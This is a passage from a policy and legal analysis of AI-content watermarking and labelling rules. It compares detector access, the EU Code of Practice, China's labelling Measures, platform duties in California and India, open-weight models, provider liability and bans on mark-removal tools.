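A flag on one short answer is too weak to justify punishing a pupil. Running the detector again adds no evidence, because the same text and key give the same score. The teacher would learn more from other work by the same pupil, earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay. Even a correct flag shows only that the AI system was involved, so the pupil may have written the essay and used the system to edit or translate it.

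Authors cannot check their own work for marks. A novelist who used a chatbot to smooth a chapter cannot find out whether it now carries a detectable mark, though a newspaper reviewing the book may be able to. The expert list protects the public from misreading weak results, but it also withholds those results from the author, who has the most at stake.

Courts already hear disputes over accusations of AI cheating in schools. A court that receives a detection result should ask for the score, the length of the text, the detector's error rate with that key on that kind of writing, and what made someone suspect the text before the test. Detectors should ideally be able to return an inconclusive answer, as Google's published detector can. A party who wants to prove that a photograph is genuine should not be able to rely on a detector finding no mark. The Code gives an accused person no right to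 have a restricted text detector run on their behalf, so they may depend on a result that only the other side could obtain.

### Open and closed detectors

One reason to open detectors to everyone is fairness to people in that position. Open detectors also let outsiders find errors like the ones Dao and colleagues found, which a provider may not notice or may prefer not to publish. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the reaction to Claude's watermark was angry and contradictory because the public had received assurances but had no way to test them.

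Providers have reasons to be cautious about public access to detectors. An open detector lets someone trying to remove a mark check whether it is gone, and lets a forger check whether a fake mark passes. People may also treat an unreliable detector's results as conclusive. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, so the company is giving researchers access first.

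The worry that access to a detector helps people remove marks is weakest for text, because a thorough paraphrase usually removes the mark whether or not the person can check the result. It is stronger for images, where someone without a detector may have to guess whether the mark is gone. Forgery is a better reason to be cautious about access for any kind of content, because it harms innocent people.

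Several designs fall between the two. A provider can limit how many checks a user makes, as the Code encourages. Google's public detector bars bulk queries, deletes uploads after returning a result and keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A company could use such signatures to detect when someone resubmits a slightly altered copy of a picture. Limits on checks hinder anyone working with many pictures, but a person with one picture may need only a few checks.

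A provider can also give the public a plain answer and accredited bodies a score. Auditors and courts need the score, but it would also help an attacker more than a plain answer would, so it makes sense to restrict it. An accused person could then ask an accredited body to run the test. The Code encourages tiered detail to avoid confusing the public, but does not require anyone to supply scores.

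Marks that anyone can check with a public key, but not forge with it, would do the most to make detection accessible. Checking would no longer depend on the provider's goodwill, and the objection about forgery would largely disappear. These marks are less robust than secret-key marks, so they are better suited to content shared honestly than to content meant to deceive.

For images and audio, open detectors with rate limits already work and seem the right default. For text, tiered access is the better choice until detectors make fewer errors.

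### Who can check what in December 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened a checker for files and kept text detection closed or limited:

| Company | Open to anyone | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio | Not among the formats the public detector reads |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | Approved research, academic and similar institutions |
| Anthropic | Signed metadata in files | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |

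Google's detector is the broadest. Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that anyone could use it. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that only selected testers had access for more than a year before then. Other people had to upload a file to the Gemini chatbot and ask, according to a guide for journalists by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters.

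Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that the detector also recognises content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This is close to the shared detector in the Code, but it covers only companies that have adopted Google's watermark. To qualify as a shared detector under the Code, it would have to be open to any signatory.

Access to text detectors varies more. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, which is close to the Code's list. It also admits some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. For now, OpenAI accepts applications only from institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results. This excludes newspaper fact-checkers, whom the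 Code lists as experts. OpenAI considers its approach consistent with its obligations, but that is hard to accept given the Code's wording.

Image checking has a similar mismatch. The Code entitles newsrooms and fact-checkers to unlimited free checks, but OpenAI lets them request higher limits on its checking service without guaranteeing approval. Google's ban on bulk queries would conflict with the same rule unless these groups have another means of access. These conflicts don't matter much to someone checking a single picture, but they would slow an independent study of error rates.

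### Five requirements for independent verification

Access to a detector is only part of what outsiders need. Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements:

1. Providers should release matched samples of output with and without the watermark, together with a detector that reports its score and the thresholds at which a score becomes a verdict.
2. They should disclose the settings they use, including the watermark's strength, whether they switch it off for predictable text, and how much of each kind of output goes unmarked as a result.
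3. An accredited body should audit how providers manage their keys. Providers should also publish their detectors' calibration and error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
4. Everyone should test under one protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Providers should share a common way to submit a text and get back a scored answer with stated error rates. The same specification should cover what happens when a file's watermark and its metadata disagree.

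A company could meet the first two on its own and at little cost. Disclosing the settings would not reveal the key, and the researchers argue that it would not make removal easier, because successful attacks do not use that information. The audit matters most for addressing the fear that providers use their marks to identify users, because only someone who can inspect the keys could settle whether they do.

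Nemecek and colleagues go too far in complaining that the Code specifies none of this, since it sets a deadline for interoperability and promises researchers free access. But it does not require scores, matched samples, a common test or an outside auditor. OpenAI has gone beyond the Code in one respect by publishing a technical report on textGrain and planning to release the technology as open source. It has also involved researchers at Cornell University, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia in studying the watermark, but this is not an audit, because OpenAI chose the researchers itself.

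Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the Commission make such requirements binding by imposing common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The Commission judged this Code adequate in July 2026, before Dao and colleagues published their error rates and before anyone outside the companies had tested the text detectors now in use. It would have to revise that judgment before it could impose common rules.

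## Which duties fall on providers, platforms and users

Once someone downloads a file, the provider loses control of it, and other companies and private users decide whether its mark survives. No detector can find a mark that has been removed. The EU's AI Act places the marking duty on providers alone, while China imposes duties on almost everyone who handles the content.

### Who can prevent each loss most cheaply

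Economists who study liability often recommend giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For marks, the answer depends on what went wrong:

| What goes wrong | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's output never gets a mark | The model developer | It may not know which products use its model |
| A product built on the model drops the mark when it converts or exports the output | The company that built the product | It may not know that the mark was there |
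| A platform strips metadata when it recompresses an upload | The platform | The metadata may contain private details |
| Somebody takes a screenshot or copies text | The model developer, by adding a watermark | Watermarks are weak in short text |
| Somebody removes the mark in order to deceive | Nobody, at low cost | The only person who could easily prevent it wants the mark gone |
| Somebody runs an open-weight model with marking switched off | The person running it | Nobody else may know who that is |

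Platforms can prevent some losses of marks that providers cannot. If five image generators sign their files and a social network strips the signatures from every upload, the generators can't fix this by improving their metadata. The network, however, can fix it for all five by changing its upload software once.

Once a screenshot has removed a picture's metadata, the person who posts it may be the only one who knows that it came from an AI system. A platform can easily ask them, but this only works if they are honest, and someone who reposts the picture later may not know the answer.

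### China's chain of duties

China's labelling Measures, in AGORA's translation, require providers to write marks into file metadata in a fixed format and add visible labels to content that could mislead the public. The visible label must also be in any file that a user downloads or exports. Providers must explain their labels in the user agreement and submit documents about labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment.

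Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of uploads and sort AI content into three categories:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata contains an AI mark | The content is AI-generated |
| The metadata contains no mark, but the user declares that AI made the content | The content may be AI-generated |
| There is no mark or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

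In each case the platform also adds its own entries to the metadata. For example, a generated video of a burst dam would count as confirmed AI content if someone uploaded the original file. If a messaging app had stripped the metadata, the video would count as possible AI content when the uploader declared it AI-generated, and as suspected AI content when the platform noticed a leftover caption. Without either clue, it would appear with no notice.

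A user's own declaration leads only to a "may be" notice. This seems odd, since the user often knows best, but the caution has some value because someone could falsely declare genuine footage AI-generated to discredit it.

Article 6 sets out what platforms must do when they detect traces of AI, but it does not clearly require them to search for unmarked content. Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the Chinese regulator, confirms in an article translated by Geopolitechs that detection is not mandatory, because many platforms cannot do it. The regulator chose metadata over watermarks for the same reason. To save platforms storage and processing costs, it also requires the metadata to record only the most recent platform, so an investigator cannot trace a video's whole route from the file.

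App stores have to ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. This is an easy way to catch developers who don't know the rules exist, but a developer can submit good documents and still ship an app that doesn't label its output.

China's Measures require users who publish AI content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the AI Act, the Measures do not exempt personal posts, so someone who posts a deepfake for fun has a duty in China but not under Article 50. The Measures can therefore apply to content that someone generates with a model they run at home, at least once they publish that content.

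### How China's rules have worked since September 2025

Yu reports that in the first four months, AI services including Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion labelled files. Platforms including Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million items. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many items should have had a notice.

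Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than two billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. That averages about 670 million every four months, three times the number of notices. This does not show that two thirds of the content went unlabelled, because many clips never reach a platform and the notices may also cover text and images.

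Yu also cites a survey in which 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% found the labels effective in alerting them to AI content. This suggests that platforms added labels, but the survey doesn't measure how much AI content platforms failed to label, because viewers can't count missing labels.

The clearest evidence of non-compliance concerns a single company. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that on 28 April 2026 the regulator announced action against three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered them to fix the problems and penalised the staff responsible. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology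 companies and had had almost eight months to comply, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain the failures.

The regulator's campaigns are harder to use as evidence because they mix missing labels with other offences. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that a February campaign penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, for violations that also included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports on a wider campaign, with 5.61 million items removed by September and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. That campaign covered false information, violent or vulgar content, and harm to minors, so its totals are weak evidence about labelling. It did lead the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo to recheck apps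 they already listed, which addresses one weakness of checking apps only before they go on sale.

Platforms also labelled content inconsistently. In March 2026 the regulator acknowledged that differing platform standards had let AI-generated and staged videos go unlabelled (Yang, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, 2026). Two months later it ordered platforms to require uploaders to label short videos before publishing them (Xinhua, *China mandates content labeling for short videos*, 2026). According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, after a trial on 12 platforms, uploaders must now choose from six labels, and platforms check new videos and work back through old ones.

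In July the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that platforms had corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times in roughly two months, removed 241,000 videos and acted against 21,000 accounts. The regulator's published examples were of staged scenes, such as a single father delivering food with his child, so these numbers don't measure AI labelling. They do suggest that requiring users to choose a label does not ensure they choose the right one, although some corrections may have been to older videos.

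*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026, Oxford China Policy Lab), the best independent account, still found many unlabelled AI videos on WeChat and Xiaohongshu (also called Rednote) in early June 2026. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Neither used a measured sample, so these observations show that gaps remained but not how large they were.

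Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Qian reports that writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain of AI notices on text they wrote themselves, and that digital artists have livestreamed their work to prove they made it. When a platform has no mark to read, it has to judge from the content, which is especially difficult when AI changed only part of a real picture. In one set of tests Qian cites, commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images and 55% on partly edited ones.

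Business interests also affect how companies apply the rules. Jimeng puts visible watermarks on free users' output but lets paying customers opt out. The Measures permit this under certain conditions, as long as the metadata mark remains. A rule meant to inform viewers has helped ByteDance sell subscriptions. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video service for customers abroad, adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can still access it and bring its videos into the country.

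Xiaohongshu has gone further than the law requires because automated accounts threaten its appeal as a place to meet real people. It handled over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April, more than 800,000 of which involved accounts run by AI. Platforms that earn money from traffic volume have less reason to look for such accounts.

Qian mainly criticizes China for having no binding measure of how well platforms must detect AI content. An inspector could partly fill this gap by uploading 1,000 known AI clips to each platform, half with intact metadata and half without, and counting how many the platform labels. Platforms should label nearly all the clips that have metadata, since they only have to read a field. The share of the others they label would show how much detection the law can reasonably require. The news site Indicator ran a smaller test of this kind on Western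 platforms in 2025, but nobody seems to have published one for China.

### Platform duties in the EU, California and India

Article 50 of the AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks, although the European Commission encourages them to do so. The EU's Digital Services Act adds some indirect pressure by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections from disinformation. According to the Commission's Guidelines, marks can help them do this. An authority could therefore ask a very large platform why it discards marks, but the platform could answer that it reduces the risk in another way.

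The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* holds a company to different standards as an AI provider and as a platform. A signatory must make best efforts to keep the AI metadata already in a picture when its AI image editor processes the file, but is only encouraged to do so when its social network processes the same file. Meta, which has signed the provider section, runs both kinds of service. The difference follows from the AI Act, which regulates providers and deployers, but it makes little practical sense because viewers lose the same information whichever service removes the metadata.

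Some platforms label AI content without such a duty. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, and in May 2026 it also began using its own signals to identify it. Its labels now appear directly below long videos and on top of short ones. The weakness of voluntary labelling is that the platform can change it at any time.

California's rule for large platforms applies from 1 January 2027. The state enacted it in October 2025 as Assembly Bill 853 and revised it in September 2026. The original version covers social networks, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users. It requires them to detect provenance data that follows established standards, tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect it. It also bars them from knowingly stripping such data, as far as technically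 feasible.

This rule relies on the easiest way to prevent loss, since a platform only has to read and keep a standard record, which takes far less effort than guessing which unmarked videos are AI-generated. The rule does little for secret-key watermarks, since a platform cannot read them without the provider's detector. The word "knowingly" may also cause disputes about software that strips metadata automatically, though a platform could hardly claim ignorance after someone had reported the problem.

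India has the most demanding rules on unmarked content. Amendments to its Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether realistic audio or visual content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label content found to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection against liability for what users post. The rules also require services that generate such synthetic content to label it and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism.

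| Place | Platform's duty when a mark is present | Platform's duty when no mark is present | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | None, but the Commission encourages platforms to preserve it | None | No platform duty planned |
| China | Read the metadata, label the content and add the platform's own entry | Label content that users declare or the platform suspects | In force since September 2025 |
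| California | Read, display and not knowingly strip standard data | None | Applies from January 2027 |
| India | Label synthetic content | Ask users and check their answers | In force since February 2026 |

Unlike California's approach, India's can catch AI content that a provider never marked. But it also gives platforms a reason to label too much, since they may lose their legal protection if they miss a deepfake and risk much less by wrongly labelling a genuine video. If a platform receives a million genuine videos a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it will label 10,000 genuine videos a day as synthetic. Until detectors improve, platforms should preserve and display reliable marks and treat guesses about unmarked content more cautiously. China's "suspected" category is an attempt at this.

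### Companies that build on another company's model

Many companies sell AI products without training a model, and some do not realise that Article 50(2) applies to them. A company can be a provider even if only its own staff use its system, so a bank that builds an internal drafting assistant can have a marking duty. A company outside the EU is also covered if people use its system's output in the EU, though the Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use.

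In Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, the lawyer Oliver Belitz argues that a company is a provider rather than a deployer if it has developed a distinct system. Calling another company's model over the internet does not settle the question. A company that puts a thin interface on a finished chatbot and only passes questions and answers back and forth is a deployer. It is probably a provider if it builds an agent with its own purpose, connects it to internal documents, adds safeguards and uses the outside model for one step. Most products fall between these two cases.

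This test does not clearly settle whether a shop that puts its own logo on someone else's chatbot is a provider or a deployer. The shop has developed nothing, which suggests it is a deployer. But the Commission's Guidelines describe a provider as a company offering a chatbot or similar application "on the Union market under its own name or trademark", and customers would see only the shop's name. The shop would be wise to choose a chatbot that already marks its output, since it would then have little more to do even if a court ruled that it was a provider.

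A provider may rely on its model supplier's marks, detector and documentation, but it must be able to show that they meet the legal standard. Belitz therefore recommends that providers procuring a model ask whether its output already carries a compliant mark, get contractual assurances and keep a right to verify them. Model developers and specialists in marking technology can also sign the Code voluntarily, which gives their customers a more definite basis for relying on them.

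How much suppliers help with marking depends on the type of content. Belitz reports that combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark became close to an industry convention for images in May 2026. Companies can also add both to pictures, sound and video themselves. Text is harder because no generally accepted method can watermark it after the model has written it, so whoever runs the model has to add the mark. When Belitz wrote in late July, it was unclear whether any large supplier marked text sent through its API, the route most product builders use.

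Suppliers have since started to offer this, but a customer can still lose the mark through its own choices. Suppose a travel company's trip planner writes itineraries. If the company uses OpenAI's interface, it has to turn the watermark on. If it uses one of several older Claude models, changing the settings that control word choice may make the watermark unreliable. If it passes the itinerary to a second model to make the tone friendlier, much of the first model's watermark may disappear. The company therefore needs to test the text that travelers receive, because the supplier's tests cover only the text before these changes.

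Belitz suggests that companies unable to obtain a suitable mark add metadata wherever the format allows, keep a searchable log or fingerprints, provide some means of detection, and document why they could do no more. This fallback was reasonable in July but is harder to defend now that some suppliers watermark text, because an authority could ask why the company did not choose one of them. A log alone is also not enough under the Code.

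When someone else turns a developer's model into a product, Article 50(2) places the duty to mark text on them and not on the developer, who could do it more easily. The developer can build a watermark into its service once, while each of its customers has to check that it works. One argument for this arrangement is that developers do not know what their customers will build, and some output, such as source code, falls outside the duty. A better rule might require developers that sell access to a model to offer a tested mark and leave it on by default, while product builders remain responsible for anything that weakens it.

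### Open-weight models

A rule requiring the developer to mark output would work only while the developer runs the model. Text watermarks usually come from the software that picks each word, not from the model's parameters. Someone who downloads the parameters also chooses that software, and can therefore run the model without marking its output.

Many people use these models through somebody else's app or website, and the provider of that app or site still has the full marking duty. Article 50(2) leaves a gap for the bare model, and this gap matters most for people with the skill to run a model themselves. Lawmakers can deal with the gap in at least four ways.

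The Code requires signatories to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata marks in their terms of use or documentation. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, a notice alerting users to this best practice is enough. The notice takes almost no effort, does not conflict with the licence, and may keep honest developers from stripping the metadata by accident. It will not stop anyone who wants unmarked output. The Code's wording covers only metadata marks, but a developer could easily mention watermarks too.

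**Revoking the licence.** California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider that licenses its system to make licensees preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider knows that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This can work well with a business that has signed a contract and wants to keep its supplier, but it works badly with anonymous downloads, because the provider does not know who has the model and cannot delete their copies. Since the duty depends on knowledge, the provider also has a reason not to check whether licensees have disabled the disclosure. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable and let people modify the software, so a provider would have to choose a more restrictive licence from the start.

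California's Assembly Bill 853, as enacted in 2025, also bars websites that host downloadable generative systems from knowingly offering systems that add no disclosures, beginning in 2027. A few large sites are easier to supervise than thousands of anonymous users, and removing a system from them would make it harder to find. But copies would remain elsewhere, and a site might remove useful research models to avoid legal trouble.

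A developer can train a watermark into a model's parameters so that its output carries the mark whatever software runs it. This is the only one of the four approaches that works when the user does nothing, so it would reach people who leave marking off without thinking about it. But Souverain found that several such marks weaken when people retrain or merge the model, so a strict duty to use them would require something developers cannot yet do reliably.

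EU law may already provide a basis for a more limited duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as presenting systemic risk, to reduce those risks. Under the Commission's Guidelines, marking at the model level may, where appropriate, be one of the measures they take. The Article 55 duty applies even if the developer publishes the model openly. An authority could therefore ask a large developer to justify releasing a model without a built-in mark, without asking the same of a university that releases a small experimental model.

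Lawmakers can also exempt bare models, as Article 50(2) in effect does, because nobody can control how their output is marked. This avoids punishing developers for what strangers do with their files, and keeps models available to researchers, including those who study watermarks. But it gives anyone with moderate technical skill a lawful source of unmarked content, and developers have less reason to improve built-in marks. Companies that sell access to closed models may also complain that they bear a burden their open competitors avoid.

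The exemption is easier to defend for the conduct of later users than for the developer's own choices. A developer can't guarantee that everyone will keep the mark, but it usually publishes sample software for running the model, and it can include marking there, switched on by default. People who copy that code would then produce marked output unless they turned marking off. The developer can also supply a detector and explain how to keep the mark working. An inspector could check all of this from the published files without finding any users.

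## Liability when a mark has been removed

Someone can strip the mark from a harmful deepfake even if the provider shipped its system with marking switched on and supplied a working detector. Whether the provider is then liable depends on whether it is legally responsible for the result, for taking care, or for completing required steps.

### Three bases of liability

Under outcome liability, which lawyers usually call strict liability, a provider is liable if its mark fails, however careful it was. Under fault liability, it is liable only if a competent provider would have used a better mark or repaired a weak one. Under process liability, it is liable if it skipped a required step, such as testing its marks, even if the omission did no harm.

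Suppose an image generator's watermark disappears whenever a popular messaging app compresses a picture. Under outcome liability, the provider is liable for every picture that loses its mark. Under fault liability, an authority has to show that a competent provider would have used a watermark that survives the app. Under process liability, the authority asks for the provider's records. A provider that tested its mark on the app, recorded the failure and looked for a remedy has met its duty, even if pictures keep losing their marks.

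Under outcome liability, a victim doesn't have to understand watermarks, and the provider, which understands them best, has a reason to improve them even when no authority is watching. But no provider can prevent every removal, so part of the liability would work as a tax on generating content. Removing a mark cleanly also destroys the evidence of which company made the content. A victim could often prove the origin only from the provider's own log, so outcome liability would give providers a strong reason not to keep one.

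Fault liability does not penalize providers for failing to do what is impossible, but the provider holds most of the evidence of its own carelessness. Process liability is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can compare records with a list of required steps, but a provider can complete every step and still produce a poor mark.

### The bases behind Article 50(2) and the Code

Article 50(2) combines strict liability for failing to mark output with a test resembling negligence for the quality of the marks. The duty to mark output and make it detectable applies regardless of effort or care, so a provider that releases unmarked pictures breaches it even if a software error caused the omission. An authority judges the quality of the marks against the state of the art and, unlike in a negligence test, makes no allowance for a small company's limited resources. If someone removes a mark,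 the removal is not in itself a breach by the provider, but at most evidence that the mark was weaker than it should have been.

Carelessness may matter more for fines than for the breach itself. The European Commission's Guidelines list the "negligent or intentional character" of an infringement among the factors that affect a fine. The EU's data protection law has a similar list, and in its 2023 Deutsche Wohnen judgment the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a company under that law only for intentional or negligent infringements. If the court interpreted the AI Act the same way, an authority could order a blameless provider to fix its marking but could not fine it. That limit would rarely help a provider that had released wholly unmarked output, since a basic check before release would have revealed the problem.

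The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mostly commits signatories to procedures. They test their marks, document their methods, train staff, and follow up on weaknesses. The Code also commits them to some results, such as robustness to typical processing, but only as far as technically feasible.

### What signing the Code protects against

Signing the Code makes supervision easier but is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It can also reduce a fine, because the Commission's Guidelines let authorities treat commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor. A signatory that opts out of part of the Code loses these advantages for that part.

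The Code is less clear about what happens when a signatory misses a measure. It defines "will" as introducing measures that a signatory must meet "to be compliant with Article 50(2) and (5)". On a literal reading, a signatory that failed to keep its compliance documents up to date would be breaking the Act, while a non-signatory that did the same would not. That can't be right, because the Code is voluntary and, as Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, creates no new legal duties. The more sensible reading is that the signatory can no longer rely on the Code to prove compliance for that measure but can still prove it in another way.

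Signing can also create evidence against a provider. A test report that records a failure is good evidence later that the provider knew about it. Some companies may respond by testing less thoroughly. Authorities could discourage this by being more lenient with providers that fix failures quickly.

The Code does not protect a signatory from private lawsuits. Anyone may complain to an authority about a breach of Article 50, but the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made this easier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault for defective products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm),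 damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate a person who lost money or reputation because of an unmarked deepfake.

### Penalties and enforcement up to December 2026

A provider that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. Jarovsky explains that the same relief applies to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. EU institutions that break the rules face fines of up to €750,000.

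These are maximums, and fines must be proportionate. Authorities also consider the gravity and duration of the breach and how much the company cooperated. Under the EU's general product rules, they can order a company to correct a product or withdraw it from the market, which could cost a provider more than a fine. Authorities have had only days to act on marking by systems that were on sale before August 2026, because the duty began to apply to those systems on 2 December.

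California's penalties are much lower for a large company. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg puts them at $5,000 per violation, with each day of non-compliance counting separately. At one violation per day, a year of unmarked images would cost about $1.8 million. The state's Attorney General or a city or county lawyer must sue to collect the penalties. Against a licensee that disables a system's marking, they can seek only a court order and their legal costs.

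China's labelling Measures contain no fines of their own. Their first article, in AGORA's translation, bases them on the Cybersecurity Law and earlier regulations on online services, and authorities punish violations under those texts. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the interim rules on generative AI services and the labelling rules in its April 2026 action against three ByteDance products. The interim rules allow warnings and orders to correct, and suspension of the service in serious cases or if the company refuses to comply. Reuters reported that the regulator gave no details of the penalties it imposed on those responsible, so outsiders cannot judge how much they would deter another company of ByteDance's size.

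*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a case that the regulator published on 15 September. A smaller technology company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. The company had not added the required metadata or any visible labels, including on exported files, and had skipped a compulsory security assessment. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. Because the assessment was also missing, it is hard to tell whether the labelling failures alone would have led to this order, but HexCode reasonably advises companies to check exported files as well as the wording on the screen.

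The Chinese regulator seems to apply the labelling duty as an outcome duty. In the published account of the Sichuan case, the missing labels are the violation, and the company's reasons for omitting them play no part. This is fair for a fixed metadata field, which any provider can write, but would be much less fair for a watermark that had to survive an attack.

### Bans on removing marks and supplying tools

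Article 50 does not forbid anyone to remove a mark. China's Measures ban every person and organisation from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, or supplying tools for doing so. They also forbid harming other people's rights through improper labelling. The Measures do not define "maliciously", although the word is meant to separate wrongdoing from ordinary file handling. The ByteDance and Sichuan cases give no guidance on its meaning, because both concerned labels that the companies had failed to add.

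In the EU, the nearest equivalent is Measure 1.2 of the Code, which works through contracts. A signatory must prohibit deployers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. The signatory is not responsible if people ignore the prohibition. Terms of use bind only those who accept them, so they do not cover someone who has never used the generator but saves one of its pictures from a social network and strips the metadata. A provider can close the account of a customer who removes marks, but it will seldom find out about the removal.

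The Code also bars signatories from selling, making available or advertising tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. Unlike the contractual prohibition, this ban also covers watermarks. But the Code binds only signatories, and people who publish watermark removers are unlikely to sign it.

Microsoft is an awkward case because it has signed the provider section and owns GitHub, where a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected thousands of stars. The Code probably doesn't cover other people's software on a hosting site, since the rest of the measure concerns a signatory's own products and separately addresses the platforms it runs. Microsoft could still remove such tools voluntarily.

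The phrase "whose purpose" excludes general software from the ban, such as a photo editor that drops metadata when it saves a file or a chatbot that can paraphrase a page. This exclusion is necessary because a ban on every program that can remove a mark would cover screenshot tools. But it also means the ban doesn't cover paraphrasing with a chatbot, which is the easiest way to weaken a text watermark.

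### DVD encryption and the word "effective"

Copyright law has included bans like these for more than 25 years. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and the EU's Copyright Directive of 2001 forbid circumventing "effective" technical measures, such as encryption, and supplying tools for doing so. Neither law protects an ordinary AI mark, because the mark doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a file. But courts have had to decide whether a measure that is easy to defeat still qualifies for legal protection.

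Film DVDs use an encryption system called CSS, and in 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that undoes it. The studios sued people who had posted the program, and the defendants argued that CSS was too weak to be effective. A federal court in New York rejected this argument in Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes (2000). Under the American statute, a measure is effective if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it requires the copyright owner's authority to gain access. The court reasoned that the defendants' reading would protect only measures that nobody could defeat, which need protection least.

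In 321 Studios v. MGM (2004), a seller of commercial DVD-copying software argued that the keys to CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, were available all over the internet. A Californian court rejected the argument, reasoning that a deadbolt is still a lock even if people can buy skeleton keys.

Under American law, a weak security measure can qualify as an access control, but not if it leaves another route to the same work unprotected. Later in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled, in Lexmark v. Static Control, that a printer maker's security check did not control access to the program inside its printers, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory.

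The EU directive defines a measure as effective if it "achieves the protection objective". In 2007 the Helsinki District Court applied this literally and acquitted defendants who had published a way around CSS. It found that free decryption software had been available to consumers since 1999, so CSS no longer achieved its objective. The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2008. The disagreement is over whether to judge a measure by how it works when nobody interferes with it, or by whether it still stops anyone.

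A ban on removing marks should follow the American approach. Under the District Court's reasoning, the ban would stop protecting a mark as soon as a free removal tool became popular, which is when the ban would be most useful. Signed metadata would never have been protected, because taking a screenshot has always removed it.

In copyright law, a generous reading of "effective" helps a company whose digital lock someone has broken. The same reading would be a mistake in Article 50(2), where "effective" describes what a provider must achieve, because it would excuse a provider for choosing a weak mark. The Commission's Guidelines mostly avoid this problem by defining robustness separately and including deliberate attacks in the definition.

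In the DVD cases, 321 Studios went out of business within months of losing in court, while free decryption programs stayed online. A ban on mark removers would probably have a similar effect, keeping them out of app stores and paid products. This would deter casual users but not a disinformation team.

Such bans can also hinder research. In 2000 the music industry invited the public to try to defeat its new audio watermarks, and a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten succeeded with most of them. The industry then warned the researchers by letter that publishing could expose them to liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001 and presented it that August, after going to court. The Act has an exception for encryption research, but a watermark is not encryption. The Code's ban on tools has no stated research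 exception, although another measure encourages signatories to join exercises that attack their marks. A signatory that published its attack software so that others could repeat a test might breach the ban.

### Intent and innocent stripping

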